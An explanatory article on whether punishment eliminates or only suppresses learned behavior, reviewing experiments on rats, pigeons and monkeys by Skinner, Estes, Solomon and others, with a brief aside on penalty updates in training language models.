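# Does Punishment Eliminate Operant Behavior or Only Suppress It?

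## What is the difference between suppressing a response and eliminating it?

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a procedure in which something an animal or person does causes something unpleasant to happen or something good to go away. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the early twentieth century, mostly with rats and pigeons and mostly with electric shock. They agree that it can make a behavior less frequent, but since the 1930s they have disagreed about whether it only suppresses the behavior, which returns once the punishment stops, or whether the right kind of punishment can eliminate it permanently. Early experiments with mild or brief punishment found that the behavior recovered, while later ones with intense shock sometimes found no recovery.

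Suppression is a reduction in responding, whether or not the response later returns. Elimination means that the response stays absent after the punishment has ended, even when an experimenter tries to bring it back. The two can look identical while the punishment lasts.

### A rat, a lever and a shock

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one experimental setup. A hungry rat is in a small box with a lever and a food tray, and some of its lever presses deliver a pellet. On a variable-interval schedule, a timer runs for an unpredictable period (say a minute on average), and the first press after it runs out delivers the pellet and restarts the timer. The rat cannot tell when a pellet is ready, so it presses at a fairly steady rate all session. Experimenters like this schedule because any change in a steady rate is easy to see.

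The lever press is an *operant response*, an action whose frequency depends on its past consequences. When food makes the rat press more often, the process is called *reinforcement*. If the experimenter disconnects the feeder, the rat presses for a while and then mostly stops. Both withholding the food and the resulting decline are called *extinction*. In *punishment*, the experimenter instead wires the lever so that a press also shocks the rat's feet. Usually the food keeps coming, so the rat has reasons both to press and to avoid pressing.

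If lever presses bring shock only while a light above the lever is on, a rat that learns the arrangement will press in the dark and hold off in the light. The light has become a *discriminative stimulus*, a cue that signals what consequence a response will have. The rat has not lost the habit of pressing, though an observer who watched only the lit periods might think it had.

Punishment can also take something away. Suppose a rat gets free food pellets, but each lever press cancels the next one. Psychologists call this negative punishment. It is easy to confuse with extinction, since in both cases the rat presses and gets no food. According to *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018), in negative punishment the rat loses the food only if it presses, while in extinction pressing makes no difference to the food.

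In *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, Church (1963) used "punishment" for any procedure in which a noxious event depends on a response, and left its effect on behavior as something to find out. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues include the effect in the definition, so a shock too weak to reduce responding is not a punisher. Church's usage suits this question better because the other definition excludes every case in which the procedure failed to reduce behavior.

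### Two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

In psychology, "negative reinforcement" means that a response becomes more frequent ("reinforcement") because it removes or prevents something ("negative"). A rat will learn to press a switch that turns off a shock from the floor of its box, which is called escape. It will also learn to press a switch that postpones a shock that has not yet come, which is called avoidance. Neither is punishment, although experimenters may use the same shock generator to punish. The confusion is old. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to establish the study of operant behavior, himself used "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment in the 1930s.

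Some machine-learning papers have brought the confusion back. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A correct answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. They then split the training signal in two and trained some models on the wrong answers alone, a method they call negative sample reinforcement. For a problem *x*, with π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model produces answer *y*, training minimizes

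Σ π(*y*|*x*), summed over the wrong answers *y*.

That sum is the model's chance of answering wrongly. Each update lowers the probability of a wrong answer that the model has produced. A psychologist who had to put this in one of the older categories would choose punishment, with reservations. It takes an experiment to find out whether a shock will reduce lever pressing, whereas the training update is mathematically designed to reduce the probability of the wrong answer directly. The update also doesn't require an unpleasant event.

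In what follows, negative reinforcement always has the psychologists' meaning. The machine-learning step goes by the name of *penalty*, or *negative update*.

### Why a drop in pressing says little about learning

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will not press when it has just eaten its fill. It still knows how, since it presses again when it is hungry. What an animal does at a given moment depends on what it has learned and on other factors, such as hunger, fear, the room it is in, and what else it can do. A change in any one of these can stop the pressing completely.

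In an example from Church, a rat has learned to press a lever for food whenever a sound comes on. One day the press also brings a shock. The rat squeaks and jumps back, the shock and the sound stop, and the rat eats its pellet. Later in training, the rat still moves toward the lever when the sound comes on but does not press it, so the sound still affects its behavior. Church listed competing explanations, any of which can produce the missing press, including fear of the surrounding cues, another movement that interferes with pressing, and a true weakening of the response.

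Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues make a similar point about modern experiments. A rat may stop pressing a lever because it has learned that pressing causes shock, or because it has come to fear the lever and the box. Counting presses does not distinguish these explanations, but adding a second, unpunished lever can help. If the rat stops pressing only the punished lever, it has learned about that response, whereas if it stops pressing both, general fear is the more likely cause. Even a clear result, however, shows only what the rat has learned about shock, not whether it still remembers that pressing brings food.

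In *Punishment*, an address printed in 1964, Solomon suggested that earlier theorists had overlooked this difficulty. Edward Thorndike had concluded that punishment does not weaken habits directly but works by making the learner do something else. If a punished rat sits in the corner instead of pressing the lever, the sitting may have displaced an intact habit, or the habit may have weakened first, so that the rat sits because it is less inclined to press. Solomon wrote that "Thorndike could not tell" which had happened. The same objection applies to anyone who concludes that the habit is gone because the rat has stopped pressing.

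### Four tests of elimination

Experimenters cannot observe a habit directly, so they put the animal in situations where a surviving habit should affect its behavior. They mostly use four tests, which range from lenient to demanding.

**No responding while punishment is in force.** A driver who slows down beside a police car passes this test. Passing shows that the shock, or something that accompanies it, is controlling the animal's behavior now, but not how the animal will behave later.

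One test of elimination is to disconnect the shock and see whether the rat still refrains from pressing the lever. If it does, the suppression has outlasted its cause, which is a substantial result. But a rat that never presses never finds out that the shock is off, so it may still have the habit but expect a shock. If food is still available, a few stray presses can teach the rat to press again, so apparent recovery may be partly new learning. If food is not available, pressing will fade anyway through extinction. A rate of zero therefore means little without a comparison group that went through the same sessions but never received a shock. It also matters whether the experimenter watched for an hour or a month.

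**No responding after a change of context or a free reward.** Some experimenters train a rat to press a lever in one box, punish pressing in a second box that looks and smells different, and then put the rat back in the first. If pressing returns, they call it *renewal*. Others drop a few free pellets into the tray, and if pressing then returns, they call it *reinstatement*. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews the box-changing design in rats that worked for alcohol or cocaine. The measure of relapse is how much more the rat responds in the original box than in the one where it stopped. Because the tests give no drug, the extra responding must come from something the rat had already learned. Punished responses quite often return in such tests.

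A punished rat passes the test if it presses the lever no more often than an untrained rat, which will still bump it now and then. A pass rules out the simplest way the response could have survived, which is that it was suppressed in only one place. The rat may still have a fear that has spread to both boxes, or a habit that some untested cue would bring back.

In the last test, researchers restore the reward and measure how long the animal takes to relearn the response. If the response was eliminated, the animal should relearn it no faster than a naive animal would learn it. Faster relearning means that some of the original learning must have remained, even if no other test revealed it.

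Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, base their case for erasure largely on how quickly mice relearn a response, though they used signals for food and no punishment. The mice heard two tones, each followed by sugar water half the time, until they licked in anticipation. One group then underwent ordinary extinction, hearing tone A repeatedly without sugar. Another group had the same unrewarded trials mixed with trials in which tone B was still rewarded. Both groups stopped licking to tone A. When sugar followed tone A again, the ordinary group resumed licking within a few trials, far faster than it had first learned. The mixed group took about as long as it had the first time. Although both groups had stopped licking, they had kept very different amounts of the original learning.

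Relearning at a beginner's pace does not prove that the habit is gone. An animal could also relearn at that pace if a surviving habit sped it up and leftover wariness slowed it down by the same amount. This is a real concern with punishment, because a shock should leave the animal wary of the lever. Something similar may have happened in the mice. Forty percent of the mixed group never resumed licking to tone A, and Jeong and colleagues suggest that having once unlearned the association may have made them hesitant to act on it again, a hesitation that an animal with no history would not have.

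For the same reason, passing a harder test does not guarantee passing an easier one. A rat could pass the hardest test by relearning slowly in the box where it received shocks, yet fail an easier one by pressing briskly in another box. An experimenter therefore needs all four tests to argue for elimination. If pressing clearly returns even once, above the level seen in untrained or merely excited animals, that is enough to show that the response survived. But sessions without such a return cannot prove elimination, however many there are, because pressing might still return in an untested room, after a longer delay or with a different cue.

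### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, two rats, X and Y, each press a lever 40 times a minute on a variable-interval schedule that makes a pellet available about once a minute. The experimenter then adds a shock to every press and leaves the feeder on. Both rats fall to 2 presses a minute.

That drop reduces the rats' food by only about a third. At 40 presses a minute, a rat collects each pellet almost as soon as it is ready, or about 59 an hour. At 2 presses a minute, spread at random, it collects each pellet an average of half a minute after it is ready, or about 40 an hour. Meanwhile, its shocks fall from 2,400 an hour to 120. This trade-off alone could lead a rat that knew perfectly well how to get food from the lever to settle at 2 presses a minute.

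The experimenter now switches off the shock and runs the remaining tests, with an untrained rat for comparison.

| Condition | Rat X | Rat Y | Untrained rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before punishment (presses per minute) | 40 | 40 | – |
| Last day of punishment | 2 | 2 | – |
| Shock off, feeder off, same box | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Shock off, feeder off, different box | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Shock off, feeder off, after a few free pellets | 22 | 1 | 1 |
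| Feeder back on: sessions needed to reach 40 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

On the last day of punishment, Rat X and Rat Y looked the same. The tests showed that Rat X had kept its habit, while Rat Y's results are the best evidence of elimination these tests can provide. If Rat Y had pressed 27 times a minute in the other box, that result alone would mean that its failure to press in the first box counted as suppression tied to a place.

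A critic could still argue that Y has kept the habit and is only afraid of the lever. Solomon expected conditioned fear to fade once the shocks stop, so if the critic is right, Y should start pressing again without new training after enough shock-free time in the box. The longer Y stays at the untrained rat's level during that time, the weaker the critic's explanation becomes.

### Solomon's four outcomes

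How real animals respond depends heavily on the punishment, and they do not divide into an X and a Y. Solomon arranged the results then available for rats, cats and dogs by shock strength, from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The punished behavior was always one the animal had first learned for reward.

An animal notices the weakest shocks and may become more active, but it does not stop responding. If a shock regularly accompanies food, it can even become a cue that pressing produces food, and the rat may press more. A somewhat stronger shock suppresses responding temporarily. The animal stops or slows, then recovers so completely that it seems no different from before. A still stronger shock causes partial but lasting suppression, and the response returns only some of the way. The strongest shocks suppress the response completely, with "no observable recovery."

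The word "observable" limits what complete suppression shows. Temporary suppression fails the second of the four tests outright, and partial suppression fails it to varying degrees. Complete suppression passes it, but only for as long as the experimenter kept watching. A response can count as completely suppressed even if no one moved the animal to a new box, gave it free food or timed its relearning. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues go further than Solomon when they write that severe punishers suppress responding completely and permanently, because no period of observation can establish that the suppression is permanent.

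Solomon set out the range to explain why capable experimenters kept contradicting one another. Changing the intensity alone could produce any of the four outcomes, and experiments usually differed in other ways too. Shocks varied in duration as well as strength, and the strain of rat mattered, since albino rats withstood punishment better than hooded ones. Some of the best-known experiments did not use shock. In Skinner's 1938 experiment, the punisher was a slap on the paw from the lever.

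## Why did Thorndike, Skinner and Estes conclude that punishment only suppresses?

Thorndike used an even milder punisher than a slap. In the experiments that changed his mind about punishment, it was the word "wrong."

After watching cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes, Thorndike concluded that reward stamps a response in and punishment stamps it out. In his 1913 statement of this law, which Church quotes, a "satisfying state of affairs" after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, and an "annoying state of affairs" weakens it. Thorndike called a state annoying if the animal does nothing to preserve it and often acts to end it. By 1932 he had kept the part of the law about reward but mostly given up the part about punishment. He reported that reward always strengthened a connection substantially, while punishment weakened it "little or not at all."

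The new evidence came from experiments in which people gave mostly verbal answers and the experimenter said "right" or "wrong." Hearing "right" made people more likely to repeat an answer, but hearing "wrong" did not make them less likely to repeat it.

Skinner thought the mildness of this punisher was probably an advantage. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), he argued that severe punishment has side effects, such as fear, that make it hard to see whether the response itself has weakened. William Estes, a psychologist who worked with Skinner around 1940, took the opposite view. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (1967), he complained that Thorndike's revised law rested almost entirely on punishments that caused little or no pain. He also could not see why animals should have evolved qualitatively different mechanisms for learning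 from good and bad outcomes.

Skinner's point holds only if strong and weak punishers differ in the size of their effect and not in its kind. If punishment weakens a response only above some level of severity, no experiment that used a word as the punisher could have shown this.

### Skinner's paw-slap experiments

Skinner (1938), in *The Behavior of Organisms*, supposed that reward builds up a stock of responses, which he called the reflex reserve. When the food stops, the rat presses the lever quickly at first and then more and more slowly as the reserve runs down. Punishment might slow the pressing by removing responses from the reserve, which Skinner called negative conditioning, or it might leave the reserve full and hold back the responses for a while, as fright does.

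Skinner counted every press the rat made after the food stopped. If a slap cancels a press the way a pellet adds one, a punished rat should make fewer presses in total. If the slap only frightens the rat, it should make the missing presses later and reach the same total.

Other psychologists also used this count to measure the strength of a habit. Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld argued in their 1950 textbook *Principles of Psychology* (reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) that the number of presses after the food stops is a better measure than the rate of pressing while food is coming. That rate depends on such things as how long the rat takes to chew a pellet. In an experiment by Williams, rats earned between 5 and 90 pellets before the food stopped. Those that had earned more pellets made more unrewarded presses, up to a point where extra pellets made little difference.

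To punish a rat for pressing the lever, Skinner mounted an electrically driven hammer behind the panel that knocked the lever sharply upward against the rat's paws. He preferred this to shock because rats press with about the same force each time, so the slap was fairly constant.

In the best-known experiment, Skinner periodically rewarded two groups of four rats for pressing a lever for three days, then gave both groups two hours of extinction on each of two days. One group received a slap for every press during the first ten minutes of the first day. Their pressing dropped and stayed low for some time, then recovered fully. By the end of the second day, the two groups had made nearly the same average number of presses. Skinner concluded that there was "no evidence whatsoever" for negative conditioning.

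Eight rats and ten minutes of slaps in four hours are a small basis for a general claim. The groups also differed before extinction, when the rats that were later slapped made about 25 percent fewer unrewarded presses per pellet. Skinner argued that this made his result more impressive, because those rats should have made fewer presses in extinction and did not. He even noted that one could argue the slaps had added to the reserve. But with only four rats in each group, the two groups may have finished level partly by chance.

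A longer course of slaps had given a different result. Skinner gave four rats two days of ordinary extinction, then turned on the slapper 20 minutes into the third day's session and left it on for the rest of that hour and all of the fourth day's session. After the first slap the rats pressed again at once and kept pressing rapidly for two or three minutes, then almost stopped. On the fifth day, with the slapper off, they still pressed very little.

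Skinner admitted that this looked like a reduced reserve, but he attributed it to fear. He argued that the slaps had continued long enough to bring the rats' fear of the lever close to its maximum, and that on the last day the rats pressed too seldom to learn that the lever was now safe. His explanation is reasonable, but it let him treat recovery as evidence of an intact reserve and a lack of recovery as evidence of lasting fear. Deciding between fear and a weakened habit would require removing the fear separately.

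Skinner also tried slaps while food was still available. Twelve rats received a pellet every four minutes, and for four days they also received a slap midway between pellets. Their pressing rate fell significantly only on the second day. He later gave eight of the rats more and more slaps until every press brought one, and their rate hardly changed. When he turned the slapper off, they pressed less, and when he turned it back on, their rate quickly rose. By then the slap was hardly punishing them, and it may have become a cue for food, as Solomon's weakest shocks could.

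Skinner warned that the slap was "relatively weak" and not necessarily comparable with a strong shock, but he doubted that a stronger punisher would produce a different result. He thought that if strong punishment could reduce the reserve, mild punishment should have reduced it a little, and that his tests were sensitive enough to detect that.

### Estes's experiments with shock

Estes wanted to know whether painful punishment would have effects as large and uniform as those of reward. In the experiments for his 1944 monograph, he shocked rats immediately after they pressed a lever. The shocks reliably suppressed pressing, and stronger shocks or longer periods of punishment suppressed it more deeply and for longer. For a time Estes believed he had been wrong to doubt that punishment directly weakened a response just as reward strengthened it. He changed his mind because of what the rats did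 after the shocks stopped.

In Experiment F, Estes trained rats on a four-minute fixed-interval schedule, on which the first press after four minutes brings food. Of the two groups he would later punish, one trained for an hour, long enough to earn about 15 pellets, and the other for five hours, long enough to earn about 75. A comparison group trained for an hour and was never shocked. Estes then stopped the food for all the rats. For the first 40 minutes, every press by the punished rats brought a shock. On each of the next four days, all three groups had an hour of extinction without shock.

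The unpunished rats pressed less each day, as rats in extinction normally do. The punished rats started out pressing far less than the unpunished rats, then increased their pressing even though it produced no food. The punished group with one hour of training reached the unpunished group's level, and the group with five hours exceeded it, which Estes called compensatory recovery.

### Why a crossing curve counted against simple weakening

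In an invented example based on Skinner's idea of a reserve, a rat has 320 presses left when the food stops, and in each session it makes half of those that remain. In session 1, shock cuts its presses from 160 to 40. The table compares a shock that also destroys 200 of the remaining presses with one that destroys none but makes the rat afraid until session 4.

| Presses in each session | 1 (shock on) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
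|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Shock destroys 200 presses | 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Shock only frightens the rat | 40 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 45 |

If the shock eliminated presses, the shocked rat would start session 2 with a weaker habit than the unshocked rat. Without food to rebuild the habit, its pressing could only decline and would stay below the unshocked rat's. The two curves would get closer as both approached zero, but they would never cross.

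If the shock only frightened the rat, the rat still has the presses it didn't make. At the start of session 3, the unshocked rat has 80 presses left and the frightened rat has 240. As the fear fades, the frightened rat presses more than the unshocked one.

Estes put the argument in terms of the strength of the response, so it does not depend on a literal stock of presses. He reasoned that if shock merely sped up extinction, the punished rats' pressing should have continued to fall after the shocks ended, and their curve should never have crossed the unpunished rats' curve.

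The punished rats' pressing rose before their curve met the unpunished rats' curve, and that rise is stronger evidence of suppression than the meeting itself. Extinction eventually brings every group's pressing close to zero, so the curves will meet whatever the shock did.

The shocks may not explain the crossing, because the rats that crossed had trained for five hours and the unpunished rats for only one. Williams had found that rats press longer in extinction after more rewards, so the five-hour group might have ended up higher even without shocks. The punished rats that had trained for only one hour caught up with the unpunished rats but did not pass them. Skinner's slapped rats had trained as long as their comparison group and must have pressed faster than that group at some point to catch up with its total, but there were only four of them.

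Estes considered two ways to explain the rise in pressing without fear. One was that shock had made the box different from the one in which the rats learned to press, and removing the shock made it familiar again. The other was that getting neither food nor shock was better than getting shock without food, and this improvement encouraged the rats to press. Estes rejected both explanations because they implied that rats should recover relatively more after stronger punishment, and his rats had recovered less. In 1966, Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested that the shock had signaled that no food was available. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) returned to this idea with a similar experiment.

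### Testing whether fear was responsible

Estes and Skinner had found in 1941 that a signal that regularly preceded an unavoidable shock made rats stop what they were doing, even though their behavior had not caused the shock. Psychologists call this a *conditioned emotional response*. Estes thought punishment might work the same way. A punished rat sees and touches the lever just before each shock, so it would come to fear the lever and, to a lesser extent, the rest of the box.

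If so, shocks unrelated to pressing should also reduce it. In Experiment B, Estes trained rats on a one-minute variable-interval schedule and then stopped the food for a ten-minute session in which every press brought a brief, severe shock. In Experiment I, after the same kind of training, he gave shocks about every 30 seconds during a ten-minute session, but never during a press or immediately after one. In both experiments the shocked rats pressed less than rats in ordinary extinction, and the reductions were similar.

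According to Church, these results show that the effects of the two kinds of shock were of the same order of magnitude, but not that they were equal. The results came from separate experiments, and Estes had not matched the number or timing of the shocks. In Experiment I, a rat received about 20 shocks whatever it did, while in Experiment B a rat could avoid further shocks by not pressing. Church concluded from later experiments that shock suppresses a response more when the shock depends on that response. Fear of the surroundings could therefore explain some of the effect of punishment, but probably not all of it.

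Experiment J tested the fear more directly. Estes trained two groups of rats on the four-minute schedule, then stopped the food and shocked every press for ten minutes. Next he removed the levers and put one group back in the boxes for two separate hours, while the other group stayed out. He then returned the levers and gave both groups six one-hour sessions of extinction. The rats that had spent time in the boxes without levers recovered much faster.

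These rats could not press during the two extra hours, so they could not learn that pressing was now safe. They also got no food in the box, which should have weakened their habit if it had any effect. They could learn that the box no longer brought shocks. Their faster recovery therefore suggests that fear had been holding back a habit that was still there. The experiment removed fear separately, which Skinner's experiments had not done, and it is better evidence for suppression than the crossing curve. But the punishment lasted only ten minutes, so the experiment could not establish what would remain of the habit after a long course of severe shocks.

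### The results that did not fit

In 1967, Estes wrote that his theory's main difficulty, even with the facts available in 1944, had been explaining why a long period of severe punishment could evidently delay recovery "indefinitely." If the suppression comes from fear, and fear fades once the shocks stop, the rat should eventually press again.

Estes dealt with this by adding another process. He proposed that with enough punishment, the rat learns to withdraw from the lever, and this new habit interferes with pressing. He later considered this addition the weak part of the theory. No direct observations supported it, and rats often learn to avoid shock much more slowly than they learn to stop a punished response.

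Skinner's rats had behaved similarly on a smaller scale. They recovered after ten minutes of slaps but barely recovered after slaps spread over two days, at least on the one day he watched them before bringing back the food. When he brought it back, their pressing rose much as it had when he first rewarded them periodically. If the habit had been intact, their pressing might have returned faster, although lingering fear could have slowed it.

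Both men therefore had results in which more punishment was followed by less recovery. They attributed this to lasting fear or a competing habit, and either explanation may have been right. But the evidence that a punished habit survives came mainly from brief punishment, and the results of longer punishment did not settle whether it does.

### From the laboratory to *Walden Two*

In 1948 Skinner published *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community that does not use punishment. Its founder, Frazier, says that punishment does not make an act less likely in the long run. Five years later, Skinner made the same claim in his own name.

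*Science and Human Behavior* describes the slap experiment but doesn't say that the punishment was a slap. Skinner wrote that when an experimenter punished the first responses in extinction, the rate dropped, then rose again after the punishment ended, and "eventually all responses came out." He then made a stronger claim than he had in 1938, that "even under severe and prolonged punishment," the rate would rise again once the punishment had stopped.

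He conceded that after such punishment it is hard to show that all the original responses eventually appear. Instead he relied on the finding that, after a given time, the response rate is no lower than it would have been without punishment. In extinction this test is very easy to pass, because unpunished animals eventually stop responding too, so even a punished animal that never responds again will end up matching them.

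Skinner had other reasons for opposing punishment. He believed that it leaves people anxious and inclined to escape or retaliate, and that it sets up a conflict between the punished act and whatever the person does to avoid it. He preferred to reward behavior incompatible with the unwanted behavior, or to let the unwanted behavior die out by withholding its reward, as when a parent ignores a child who misbehaves to get attention. These objections would hold even if severe punishment sometimes eliminated a response.

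### Solomon's charge

In his 1963 address, Solomon said he admired the kindness of Skinner's conclusions but found their scientific basis "shabby." He called the belief that punishment does not really weaken habits a "legend" that probably began with Thorndike, and he suspected that it had discouraged research on punishment between 1930 and 1955. He also found it odd that people who said punishment was too weak to control behavior often said it was strong enough to cause neurosis, psychosomatic disease and even death.

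Solomon argued that conflicting evidence had been available even in 1938. He cited a 1927 experiment by Warden and Aylesworth, in which rats learned to choose the right one of two alternatives faster and more reliably if wrong choices brought a shock than if the only consequence was a reward for right ones. He added that experiments in the 1940s and 1950s had shown how long rats and dogs would go on responding to avoid a shock.

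This evidence counts against the idea that punishment is a poor way to control behavior, but it has less bearing on whether the punished habit survives. Warden and Aylesworth's rats always had a rewarded alternative, so they could have kept the tendency to make the wrong choice but had no reason to act on it. Their result is open to the same objection that Solomon raised against Thorndike. An animal that keeps responding to avoid shock shows that shock can have lasting effects, but experimenters had not first trained that response with food and then tried to eliminate it.

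In Skinner's defense, he reported in 1938 the experiment that seemed to contradict him alongside the one that supported him, and he warned readers that the slap was weak. Estes then replaced the slap with painful shock and still saw pressing recover. In his 1953 book, Skinner complained that knowledge of punishment and its alternatives remained "at the level of casual observation." Solomon credited him with writing about 12 pages on punishment when other textbooks gave it a few words, and admitted that his own tone had been biased and that he had overstated some of his conclusions.

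The charge is fairest against Skinner's claim about severe and prolonged punishment. His own experiments had not tested it, he cited no experiment when he made it, and Estes had already found cases in which the punished behavior did not recover. "Shabby" is too harsh for the earlier, narrower conclusion that a rat briefly punished for pressing a lever still has most or all of the habit.

Skinner stood by his explanation. Fifty years after *The Behavior of Organisms* was published, he wrote that the book had explained the effect of punishment "reasonably well" (reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, 2019). He would have added only that an animal also learns to do whatever reduces its fear of the lever, and that this behavior competes with pressing.

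## What happens when the punishment is more intense?

Skinner doubted in 1938 that a stronger punisher would have changed his results. Starting in the late 1950s, other psychologists tested this by varying the strength of electric shocks. Their results cover responding both during punishment and after it ended, but only the results from afterward bear on whether the response survives.

The shocks are hard to compare because some experimenters reported the current in milliamperes, while others reported a voltage and the resistance of a resistor wired in series with the animal. Dividing the voltage by that resistance gives the maximum current, since the animal's body adds some resistance. For example, 600 volts through a 250,000-ohm resistor is at most 2.4 milliamperes, well inside the range Solomon surveyed.

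### Responding while the shock is on

Between 1959 and 1963, Azrin and several colleagues punished pigeons for pecking a key that produced food. In Azrin's 1960 experiment, the food came on a variable-interval schedule. A shock followed every peck. It reached the bird through electrodes in its back and usually lasted less than a tenth of a second. The experimenters ran many sessions at various shock strengths.

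At 10 volts the birds pecked as they had without shock. At 80 volts they pecked more slowly. At 130 volts, with slightly longer shocks, they stopped completely. Moderate shocks did not remove the habit in these birds. According to Church, pecking dropped at once, then recovered fully over a number of sessions, even though every peck still brought a shock. When Azrin turned off a mild shock, the birds sometimes pecked faster for a while than they would have if he had never punished them.

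Karsh (1962) trained rats over 75 trials to run down an eight-foot alley for food. Then, once a day for 40 days, the rats received both food and a tenth-of-a-second shock at the end of the alley. Each group received a different voltage, delivered through a 250,000-ohm resistor. Rats that received 75 volts (at most 0.3 milliamperes) ran as fast as rats that received no shock. Those that received 150 volts slowed down but kept running, and those that received 300 or 600 volts stopped within a few trials.

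The shock remained in place in the goal box throughout the 40 days, so this period did not test whether the effect lasts once punishment ends.

In a 1966 experiment with rats, suppression increased more abruptly with shock intensity. Three groups pressed a lever for food on variable-interval schedules averaging half a minute, one minute or three minutes. A separate timer with the same average interval determined when a press would produce a shock. Shocks of 0.2 and 0.4 milliamperes caused little or no suppression, but at 0.6 milliamperes nearly all the rats stopped pressing. Pressing did not consistently recover while punishment continued at the intensities that suppressed it.

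These thresholds depend as much on the procedure as on the animal. Karsh's 150-volt shock was also about 0.6 milliamperes, yet those rats kept running, perhaps because they received only one brief shock a day. In a 1965 experiment, shocks of only 0.2 and 0.4 milliamperes for every press suppressed pressing throughout nineteen one-hour sessions.

As punishment becomes more intense, responding can fall gradually rather than stop abruptly. In *The effects of punishment intensity on squirrel monkeys* (1967), Hake, Azrin and Oxford gave monkeys a brief shock after every response on a variable-interval food schedule. By raising the intensity gradually, they could hold the monkeys' response rates anywhere between normal and zero.

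### An equation for suppression, and what it leaves out

A simple formula can illustrate a smooth decline of this kind. The number 0.10 in it is invented:

R = R₀ × e^(−0.10 × I)

R₀ is the rate of responding without punishment, R is the rate with it, and I is the intensity of the shock in arbitrary units. Each extra unit of intensity reduces the remaining responding by about a tenth, and about seven units halve it. A rat that presses 40 times a minute without shock should press about 14.7 times a minute at an intensity of 10 and about 5.4 times a minute at an intensity of 20.

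To describe real animals, an experimenter would have to replace 0.10 with a number fitted to a particular apparatus and unit of intensity. Even then, the equation would have no term for time or the animal's history. It gives one response rate for each intensity, so it cannot describe a pigeon that slows down and then recovers under the same shock. The rate also never reaches zero, although real animals do stop responding.

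A rat can find out that the shock is off only by pressing, so we can't assume that an animal suppressed by 90 percent will recover only a little less than one suppressed by 80 percent. At an intensity of 20, the rat in the example presses about every 11 seconds, so it will learn within a minute that pressing is safe. At an intensity of 100, the equation predicts one press in about nine hours. With a one-hour session each day, the first press would take more than a week, and until then an experimenter couldn't distinguish this rat from one that had lost the habit. The equation assumes the same habit at both intensities and changes only the rate.

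Hake and colleagues found that when they stopped punishing their monkeys, responding recovered immediately unless suppression had been complete or prolonged.

### When the shock stops

*Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962) did the most to revive the idea of lasting suppression. Storms, Boroczi and Broen punished a handful of rats for pressing a bar for food. Although the rats had gone 23 hours without eating, they stopped pressing and did not start again for two weeks. When the experimenters then withheld food for 47 and later 71 hours, only one of four rats resumed pressing.

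That rat had evidently kept the habit through two weeks without responding, and greater hunger was enough to reveal it. The other three may have lost the habit, or they may have been too wary to act on it even after three days without food. Making the rats hungrier is a harder test than waiting, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

When Solomon's address went to print, he added a footnote citing three articles from 1963, by Karsh, by Appel, and by Walters and Rogers. He wrote that all three supported the conclusion that high intensities of punishment produce lasting suppression.

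"Lasting" is a safer word than "permanent" for these results, because recovery can take a long time. In another experiment, rats that consistently killed mice stopped after experimenters shocked them whenever they attacked. The suppression was still evident as long as 60 days after the shocks ended, but the rats eventually resumed killing. A two-week follow-up would have made some of that suppression look permanent. The timing may not carry over to lever pressing, because mouse killing, unlike lever pressing, is not trained with food.

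Other experimenters measured how quickly pressing came back. In the 1966 experiment, the rats recovered faster after weaker shocks. They also recovered faster on the shorter schedules, but the food and shock schedules had the same average, so either could have been responsible. In *Fixed-interval punishment* (1968), 33 rats pressed for milk, and they took steadily longer to recover between punishment sessions as the shock intensity increased.

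Recovery time can be measured only in animals that recover, so these two experiments support the limited conclusion that more intense shock delays the return of a response. They do not establish whether a sufficiently intense shock would stop the response permanently.

### Boe and Church's "permanent" effects

Boe and Church's 1967 paper, "Permanent effects of punishment during extinction," directly challenged compensatory recovery. *Efeitos Permanentes versus Temporários da Punição*, a thesis by Silva (2019), describes the experiment in detail and repeats it on a small scale. Boe and Church gave 60 rats three sessions on a four-minute fixed-interval schedule, then nine one-hour sessions without food. For five of the six groups, pressing the lever produced shock from the fifth to the twentieth minute of the first session without food. The shocks were 35, 50, 75, 120 and 220 volts, or roughly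 0.23 to 1.47 milliamperes.

The stronger the shock in Boe and Church's experiment, the more it suppressed lever pressing at the time and the less the rats recovered afterwards. The punished groups never caught up with the unpunished group. Boe and Church thought Skinner and Estes had seen full recovery because they had used mild punishers.

"Permanent" here means over nine hours of testing, during which pressing earned no food. The finding also depends on how Boe and Church counted presses. They added up each rat's presses over the nine sessions, expressed the total as a percentage of its presses in the last rewarded session, and took the median for each group. If a rat misses 100 presses during the shock, its running total stays 100 behind unless it later presses more than an unpunished rat, so it can count as permanently affected even if it is pressing normally the next day.

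Silva's replication used nine rats, and a press could produce a one-second shock once every 30 seconds during the same fifteen minutes. After the nine sessions without food, Silva restored the food for three sessions, rewarding each of the first five presses and then returning to the four-minute schedule.

| Rat | Last rewarded session | First session without food | Next eight sessions together | Third session with food restored |
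|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock, 1 | 362 | 127 | 178 | 526 |
| No shock, 2 | 499 | 118 | 135 | 739 |
| No shock, 3 | 496 | 176 | 172 | 496 |
| 0.5 mA, 1 | 321 | 26 | 177 | 545 |
| 0.5 mA, 2 | 201 | 30 | 89 | 497 |
| 0.5 mA, 3 | 339 | 19 | 50 | 830 |
| 1.0 mA, 1 | 647 | 104 | 210 | 1,328 |
| 1.0 mA, 2 | 252 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.0 mA, 3 | 378 | 11 | 36 | 831 |

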